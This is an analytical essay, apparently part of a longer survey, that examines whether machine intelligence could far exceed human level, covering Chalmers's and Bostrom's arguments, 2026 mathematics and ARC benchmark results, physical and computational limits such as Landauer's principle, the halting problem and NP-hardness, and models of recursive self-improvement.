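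In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. *Quality superintelligence* thinks better than people do, just as people think better than chimpanzees, which would not match people even if they had more time.

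Digital hardware helps directly with the first two. If computing power and the efficiency of AI programs keep improving at their recent combined rate, which Genewein and colleagues put at about tenfold a year, then in ten years developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. That is more than the number of people alive. The researchers count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Adding copies might not be enough to reach that level, because identical copies tend to share the same blind spots, which a vote among them cannot correct.

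The items on the list don't guarantee better thinking, and one of them, the ability to send and receive vast amounts of data, might even hinder it. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without that limit has less need of such models and might never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give language models some human abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this is enough.

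### Chalmers's equivalence premise

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) divides the argument that AI will surpass human intelligence into three premises. The *equivalence premise* is that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries. The *extension premise* is that if such AI exists, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow within decades. Both premises assume that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the work. The *amplification premise* covers the further step to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

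Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no ordinary computer program can do what a mind does. Chalmers replies that even if they are right, engineers could build artificial systems that use whatever physical processes the brain uses. Others, such as John Searle, accept that a machine could behave like a person but deny that it would understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. This is reasonable for an argument about danger, since a machine that behaved like a brilliant strategist would have the same effects whether or not it understood what it was doing.

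The remaining objection is that something non-physical affects the brain and cannot be reproduced. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not think the matter is entirely settled. Emulating a human brain would also be very hard in practice. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a working emulation would require more than a wiring map.

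David Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Any creatures intelligent enough to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers takes this objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

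### Which methods can go beyond human level

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to make greater intelligence. He argues in three steps:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. People will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any person.

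The second and third steps follow almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously an extendible method because, as Chalmers remarks, having better sex does not produce geniuses. He allows that genetic engineering might change this. But people take about twenty years to grow up, so each round of improvement would be slow, and a brain with better genes would still have slow cells and a limited supply of energy.

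Brain emulation aims for accuracy, and a perfectly accurate emulation of a person is exactly as intelligent as that person, so further work on accuracy can't make it more intelligent. But engineers could run the emulation faster, make thousands of copies or experiment with changes to it. By Bostrom's definitions, even without changes to its design, running it faster might produce speed superintelligence, and copying it might produce collective superintelligence. Chalmers reaches a different answer partly because he stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, though he accepts that fast emulations could help people find an extendible method sooner.

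Chalmers puts more emphasis on speed in his reply. He writes that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us. Such a being would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the project did. The example is less convincing as a prediction, because the project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could speed up that work only so much.

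He considers directly engineered AI much more likely to be extendible. He argues that nearly every program can be improved, and that if machine learning produces a human-level system, developers will probably be able to improve the learning procedure or train for longer. Walsh asks why this should be likely. Progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy, he says, and an algorithm often reaches a level of performance on a task that no adjustment can raise. He adds that better speech recognition has not led deep learning to improve itself.

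This last point is a good objection to an automatic intelligence explosion, but the extension premise requires only that somebody can improve the machines, not that they can improve themselves. The record since 2016 supports Chalmers on this. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three each year over the past decade, mostly through many small improvements. These efficiency gains don't prove that the best possible performance is rising, but developers have used the computing this freed up to train more capable models.

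Drew McDermott, another critic, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answers that this step needs only a small, finite extension. That extension still has to cover the gap between an average person and something beyond the most intelligent one. *Plenty of Room Above Us* suggests that this gap is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a person. AlphaGo Zero is consistent with this view, because it kept improving past the level of the best human players.

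However, some methods level off. In the *Transcendence* experiments, chess networks trained by imitation surpassed weak players but not stronger ones. A developer whose AI reached human level purely by imitating people might also get stuck. The extension premise is therefore more convincing for systems that also learn from results they can check, as long as their developers can find enough suitable problems.

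### How close the limits might be

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible level of intelligence, or close to it, in humans. The constraints on brains make this even more surprising. Bigger brains made childbirth more dangerous and required more food, so evolution favored greater intelligence only where its benefits to our ancestors outweighed these drawbacks. The resulting level need not be near the best that any system could achieve.

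Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that superintelligence is out of reach, because ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replies that if people are in the same class as ordinary computers, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of that class. Physical laws and the theory of computation limit every machine, but neither gives any reason to expect a limit at the human level.

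Walsh accepts that people are probably not close to the limits of intelligence, but he sees equally little reason to think that the limits are far beyond us. He suggests that complex systems may have limits of their own, apart from those set by physical laws. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Researchers infer this range from a pattern among primates, in which average group size rises with brain size. Intelligence might have a similar limit that nobody has yet discovered.

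Walsh suggests that the limits may be close, and Yampolskiy answers that they may be too far away to matter in practice. Neither offers a way to measure the distance, but two details in Walsh's argument favour Yampolskiy. Walsh accepts that the physical limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits on people. And Dunbar's number rises with brain size, so if intelligence has a limit of that kind, a larger machine should have a higher one. Walsh also predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about how fast machines will improve and how far they will go after that.

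### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The discussion so far assumes that it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputed this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities that different minds have in different amounts, rather than a single scale from mice to geniuses. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kelly also argued that engineers always face trade-offs and cannot make one system the best at everything.

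A few weeks before his essay appeared, a group of AI researchers and philosophers had parodied this kind of argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). They offer a mock proof that no machine can ever be larger than a person. They argue that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it might refer to height, weight, volume or some other measure, and that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. But a cargo ship is larger than a person on every ordinary measure of size, so we can tell that it is larger without choosing one.

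The parody shows that one thing can exceed another on every dimension, even when there are many dimensions. But it cannot show that machines will exceed people in every ability. An object that is large in one respect tends to be large in most others because of geometry, whereas a machine that is excellent at algebra may be poor at calming a frightened child. Chalmers makes a similar point when he restates his argument without the word "intelligence". Abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, so anyone who predicts great advances in one ability needs separate reasons to expect them in another.

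Suppose system A scores 90 on one task and 10 on another, while system B scores 60 and 50. If both tasks count equally, B averages 55 and A averages 50. If the first task counts three times as much, A averages 70 and B averages 57.5. Any single measure of intelligence depends on such weights. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of a scale on a score devised by their co-authors Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages performance over every task that a computer could in principle present and gives more weight to simpler tasks. Systems like A and B might rank differently under other weights, but a system that scores higher than another on every task ranks higher under any positive weights.

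Kelly's point about trade-offs also depends on resources being fixed. A brain that must run on 20 watts can only improve one ability by giving up some of another. A machine with thousands of times as much power can be less efficient at every task and still do all of them better, and its developers can connect specialised programs instead of building one that does everything. His argument is more useful as a warning that forecasts should consider which abilities will improve first, because a system can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything.

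### Test results in 2026

AI systems in 2026 are very uneven in ability, much as Kelly's view would suggest, but their weak areas have been changing quickly. Mathematics is the clearest case. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a simple arithmetic test that OpenAI, an American AI company, gave to children and to one of its models about five years ago. The children, aged nine to twelve, scored 60%, and the model scored 55%. By 2023 the company's best model was scoring 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

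The research organisation Epoch AI then built a harder test called FrontierMath. In a 2025 competition, it gave eight teams of mathematics students and specialists four and a half hours to solve 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19% and all the teams together solved 35%, while an OpenAI model solved 22%. Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, consists of problems that mathematicians wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a leading model from 2025, solved six of 48, or 13%.

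In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. The technology site QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, had scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch disclosed that the company had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. That access is a good reason to be careful with early scores, but it is much less likely to explain a nearly perfect one, provided that the corrected set still includes most of the 20 problems Epoch kept back.

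The Tier 4 problems all had known solutions, however, so they could not show whether machines can go beyond what mathematicians know. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests this with 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Most came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the rest were problems he liked and popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no help from people. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none.

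A score of 3% is remarkable by the standard of an ordinary mathematician. Thomas Bloom selected only problems for which a human solution would be worth publishing in a high-level journal, and mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades. The score may also understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to express it in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of those solutions came in a single release from OpenAI.

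That release came on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an unreleased model had solved at least 372 problems, using on average about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. The company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so the claimed success rate was roughly 9%, but it did not disclose which ones they failed to solve. Only 127 solutions came with computer-checkable proofs. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all without such a proof.

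Even if only the 127 checked solutions are correct, they are strong evidence that the ability of the best human mathematicians is not an upper limit for machines in this field. They are weaker evidence of original thinking. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. They also repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies tend to announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose the cost or how much people helped.

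Progress looks less even outside mathematics. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, 166, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. The gap between models and people is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, although models of that generation were already very good at mathematics.

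The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models. The higher score is also real, but it reflects both the model and its software, and another model might also have done much better with its own specialised software.

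Neither score could show that Astra is more capable than people at such games, because people can already solve all of them, and even a perfect score would show only that a machine had matched them. High scores on other tests may also not predict how well a system does ordinary work, where goals are vague and people may not notice mistakes until months later.

Comparisons with people also depend on how many people work on a problem, how long they have and what tools they use. The teams in Epoch's 2025 competition had one afternoon, while the whole mathematical profession had decades to work on Erdős's problems. A model might beat the teams without coming close to what the whole profession can do. Genewein and colleagues add that people can do more with better tools, so the human level changes. If mathematicians use AI to solve a problem, it is unclear whether the solution should count as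 a human or an AI achievement.

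## The limits that bind any intelligent system

Better tools and chips extend what people and machines can do, but the same laws of physics and mathematics apply to both, so machine intelligence cannot be unlimited. How far these laws allow it to exceed human level depends on the kind of limit and on the task.

### Energy, speed and size

When a computer erases a bit of information, for example by resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, it must give off a little heat. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the heat for each bit is at least

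E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, a brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Carlsmith's estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts it at about 10¹⁶. Takahashi estimates that a calculation on 10-bit numbers erases between 10 bits, in an ideal design, and about 33 in a more realistic one. The limit on erasures would therefore let a 20-watt machine do between 20,000 and 700,000 times as much as a brain, rather than the million times we would get by counting each erasure as a calculation. The brain figures are also guesses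 about how much arithmetic a computer would need to match a brain, since nobody has counted the bits that nerve cells erase. The comparison shows that physics allows far more computation than the brain does, but we can't use it to work out how much more intelligent a machine could be.

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. An Nvidia H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation, some seven million times what Landauer's principle requires to erase 33 bits. Takahashi concludes that physics permits an everyday device with the computing power of a brain, but that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond people. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum, though he thinks it is uncertain when anyone will build useful ones.

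*Bremermann's limit*, which the physicist Hans Bremermann proposed in the 1960s, is a limit on how fast matter can process information. A mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) cites a similar calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who found that a one-kilogram computer could perform about 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits. Lloyd's computer would have to turn its whole mass into energy, so it is not a practical design.

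The *Bekenstein bound* limits how much information fits into a region of space. For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, the maximum number of bits is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. An object with the mass and size of a brain could hold at most about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits, while a network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³. The bound is far too high to constrain any machine people now know how to build.

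The speed of light becomes a limit much sooner. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one cycle of a two-gigahertz processor. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, and Takahashi gives the same figure for the response time of a human brain. A system spread across the planet would therefore react no faster than a person if it had to consult all its parts before acting. Its designers could put a copy in every city to respond locally, but the copies would have to act without agreeing first or wait for each other. Takahashi therefore argues that adding copies cannot increase a system's advantage over its rivals indefinitely.

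Some problems have too many possible answers for even the largest possible computer to try them all. Özkural cites another estimate by Lloyd, that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. That is fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰, the number of possible 50-character texts at 8 bits per character, so a computer the size of the universe could not have tried every such text. An intelligent system therefore has to find answers without trying every possibility, and mathematics limits how often it can do so.

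### Questions that no program can always answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*. Suppose someone has written a checker that always gets the answer right. Then a programmer could do the following:

1. Write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text.
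2. Make D run forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stop at once if the answer is "runs forever".
3. Give D its own text.

D runs forever if the checker's answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so a faster computer would not help.

Kurt Gödel had found related limits in 1931. His two theorems apply to any set of axioms that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), covers ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer could check. The first theorem is that some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. The second is that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

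The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows people can do mathematics that no machine can, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Suppose someone claims that a certain program can do all the mathematics a person can. Gödel's method produces a statement that the program, if consistent, cannot prove. A person who follows the method can see that the statement is true. So the person can do something the program cannot, and the same argument works against any other program.

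The argument is weakest where it claims that the person can see that the statement is true. Gödel's proof shows only that the statement is true *if* the program is consistent, and a program can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, the person has to know that the program is consistent. Nobody knows this about a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician, and since human mathematicians make mistakes, such a program might be inconsistent.

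McCarthy gave a simpler reply. No program can guarantee to solve every problem of certain kinds, such as whether an equation in several variables has whole-number solutions. People solve such problems all the time, he wrote, but they can't guarantee to solve every one either. The theorems therefore give people no advantage over computers. Genewein and colleagues mention Penrose's further proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. Such physics would make brains different from computers, but nobody has found it.

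Events in 2026 also make Penrose's argument less important in practice. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, and the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the proof and declared full confidence in it. A defender of Penrose could answer that his argument allows machines to produce formal proofs. That is true, but then the argument gives no reason to expect machines to stop near human level on the problems mathematicians most want to solve.

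### Problems that take too long

Many problems have an answer that a computer could certainly find, given far more time than anyone has. The usual example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of places. With 20 places there are already about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has evidence that a fast method can check. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody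 has proved it.

If they are right, extra computing power helps little on the hardest cases. Suppose that each item added to a problem doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Takahashi says that on many problems the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the computing power, so an agent needs an overwhelming lead in computing power to be sure of outguessing its rivals.

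NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, though, and real problems are often easier. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was at most 0.01% too long. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, but a delivery company could have used the route in March 2003. McCarthy made the same point about people, who often solve individual NP-complete problems (the hardest ones in NP) quickly without being able to do so in general.

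Researchers do not know exactly where all these limits lie. One proposed limit, the *exponential time hypothesis*, holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's method is subexponential, which is faster than researchers thought possible but not fast enough to put 3-SAT in P. The difference can still be huge. With 100 variables, 2ⁿ has 31 digits, while 2^√n, one example of subexponential growth, is 1,024.

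OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, and three specialists agreed to help organise an independent review. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that the third, Ryan Williams, had long doubted it and told AFP that he felt vindicated. If the proof survives, people had mistaken a limit of the methods they knew for one that binds every intelligent system.

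Other results from the same weeks made limits firmer:

- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even doing slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard. The proof has a Lean certificate, but at the time of its release hardly anyone had understood it.
- Anthropic's Claude produced a proof that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent*, a quantity that for a two-by-two table of numbers is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's own warning that no human mathematician had checked it.
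- The work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to some power, which is 3 for the method taught in school. Many researchers expected the best possible power to be 2. OpenAI claims that it is exactly 9/4, according to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

The last claim matters for AI because neural networks spend most of their computing on such multiplications. If it is right, doubling the size of very large tables must multiply the work by at least about 4.8, whatever the algorithm.

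Yampolskiy is too optimistic when he suggests that a different kind of computer, such as a quantum computer, could avoid most of the limits from complexity theory. Quantum computers would be much faster at a few known problems, such as factoring large numbers, but nobody has found a fast quantum method for NP-hard problems. An AI-produced proof in November also rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He adds that most specialists never expected those speed-ups to exist.

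### The best possible agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence makes it possible to ask what the most intelligent possible system would be like. An agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

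Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It follows a simple recipe:

1. List every program that could be producing what the agent observes, including its rewards.
2. Give shorter programs more weight, and shift the weight towards those that have predicted the observations well.
3. For every possible plan, use the weighted programs to work out the expected total reward.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

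Nobody can build AIXI, because its list of candidate programs includes some that run forever without producing the next prediction, and the halting problem means no method can reliably remove them. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

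AIXI, a theoretical agent, serves as an upper bound on intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, it starts ignorant and has to learn about its environment by acting and observing. It has the best weighted average score over all the environments considered, but a specialised chess program can still beat it at chess. Its score is finite because the weights add up to no more than 1.

There may be much left to gain even though the score is finite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the same progress can look bounded on one scale and unbounded on another. A system that makes one mistake in a hundred tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes one mistake in a million is 99.9999% reliable. Their reliability differs by less than one percentage point, but the better system goes 10,000 times as long between mistakes. Critics also question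 whether a high average score across every world that a computer could simulate is what makes a system useful or dangerous in this one.

### Chaos, slow experiments and solved games

Better thinking cannot replace missing information, and in some systems even excellent information soon runs out. A system is *chaotic* if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially:

error after time t = δ₀ × e^(λt)

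Here δ₀ is the error at the start and λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once the error is ten times its starting size. That takes 3.3 doublings, or just under a week. If every instrument were a thousand times more accurate, the error could grow ten-thousandfold before reaching the same size, but this would take only 13.3 doublings, or 27 days. The thousandfold improvement adds 20 days, and a second one would add only another 20. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones.

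Averages are often easier to predict, which is how anyone can know in January that July will be warmer. People are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that they may learn of a prediction and change their plans. Ord lists chaotic systems and other agents among the things that even an optimal reasoner might be unable to predict. These limits on prediction would not necessarily restrict what such a system could do to the same extent, since a driver can steer a car without predicting the whole journey.

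Experiments also take time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years lasts at least five years. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thought and two years of waiting for results. An infinitely fast thinker would still need two years, making the project only five times as fast. It might design better experiments or run many at once, and simulation could replace some of them. But Takahashi notes that simulating a new physical process in enough detail generally takes longer than the process itself, because the computer must track much smaller parts.

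Games show clearly how a task can limit performance. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, the game Samuel's program had learned, is a draw if both sides play perfectly, just as noughts and crosses is. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, the first player can always win. A superintelligence that moved second would lose to a simple program with the winning moves stored in a table.

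### Ceilings below the physical maximum

Progress could stop long before it reached any of these absolute limits. Ord describes six ceilings that AI might run into:

| Ceiling | What sets it | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Chaos, missing evidence, games that cannot be won | Nothing |
| Resources | The energy and matter within reach | Expansion into space, which would be slow |
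| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip | A different kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network | A different kind of program |
| Data | What nobody has recorded or measured | New observations and experiments |
| Earlier stalls | Weaknesses in the AI that begins the process | Help from people, or a fresh start |

A system can improve only up to the lowest limit that applies to it. Runaway improvement might level off far below the limits of intelligence itself, and at different points for different developers' systems. Ord complains that discussions of runaway improvement sometimes assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and therefore treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

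Differences in available resources could create large gaps between intelligent systems. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. A machine that used the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used only the Sun, but it would take a very long time to spread that far because nothing can travel faster than light.

The limits on algorithms and data are more likely to matter soon. Ord says that even with unlimited computing, performance may level off on tasks where no program can check the answers. A developer could then have a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but has no good way to learn from practice how to run a school.

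These lower ceilings can all rise when people change their methods, as happened with Go programs when learning replaced hand-built rules. They are still the best support for the view that AI will stop near human level, but only the ceiling on data has an obvious connection with human level, since people wrote so much of what language models learn from.

### How high the ceiling is for different tasks

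People already play noughts and crosses nearly as well as possible, and the best checkers players come close to perfect play. People also make so few mistakes in many everyday tasks, such as recognising a friend or reading a page aloud, that a machine could be faster or cheaper but hardly more accurate. Nobody can beat chance at predicting a fair lottery, and no realistic improvement in measurement would let us forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year.

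The limit on performance is far above human ability in arithmetic, in searching large collections of text, and in any work that a machine can divide among thousands of copies. It is also well above human ability in Go, where machines already beat the best players, though nobody knows how much better perfect play would be. The same is probably true of mathematics, since proof checkers such as Lean can verify proofs too long for any person to read.

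Nobody knows where the limits lie for many of the tasks that matter most to the argument about danger. There is no theory of how persuasive a message could be, or of how much better a strategist could be than the best general when the enemy is also thinking. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of two centuries ago. Physics may permit all three, but whether anyone can do them depends on details of cells, brains and oceans that nobody has measured yet.

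## Whether machines could keep improving themselves

A high limit on machine ability matters to the argument about danger only if AI systems can get somewhere near it. The fourth premise is that engineers can get a good part of the way. People might do this without help from machines, given enough time. But the worry usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this works well, machines could approach their limits in years instead of centuries, and people would have little time to react.

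### Good's argument and the amplification premise

Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

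Good's argument gives a direction but no distance. Each machine might design a slightly better one, and yet all the improvements together might be small. Chalmers tries to fill this gap with his argument for the amplification premise, the step from AI that surpasses every human to superintelligence:

1. People build a machine that is more intelligent than they are.
2. Because it is more intelligent than its designers, it can design a better machine than they could. It can therefore design one better than itself.
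3. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
4. After enough improvements of sufficient size, the result is superintelligence.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

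Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects a 10% increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also built on other mathematicians' work, and his case doesn't show whether the next increase in ability would help as much. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only over the range that leads to superintelligence.

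Chalmers distinguishes the ability that grows through repeated self-improvement from the abilities people care about. Programming skill might improve rapidly this way while skill at waging war or making peace hardly changed. A capacity for improvement also has no effect if nobody uses it. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people may decide to stop the work, or the machines may have reasons not to build successors.

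### The growth equation

Several recent models turn the question of returns into a single equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

Here A is the system's capability, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present capability affects further progress. It follows from the equation that each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The differences soon become enormous:

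| Value of r | Type of growth | Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same amount each year | 512 years |
| ½ | In proportion to the square of time, eventually | About 23 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 year |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity on a definite date | About 17 hours |

When r is below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. When r is exactly 1, the doublings take equal time. When r is above 1, they get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, which is two years in the last row of the table. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Those who use the equation think it might accurately describe part of the process, before something stops it.

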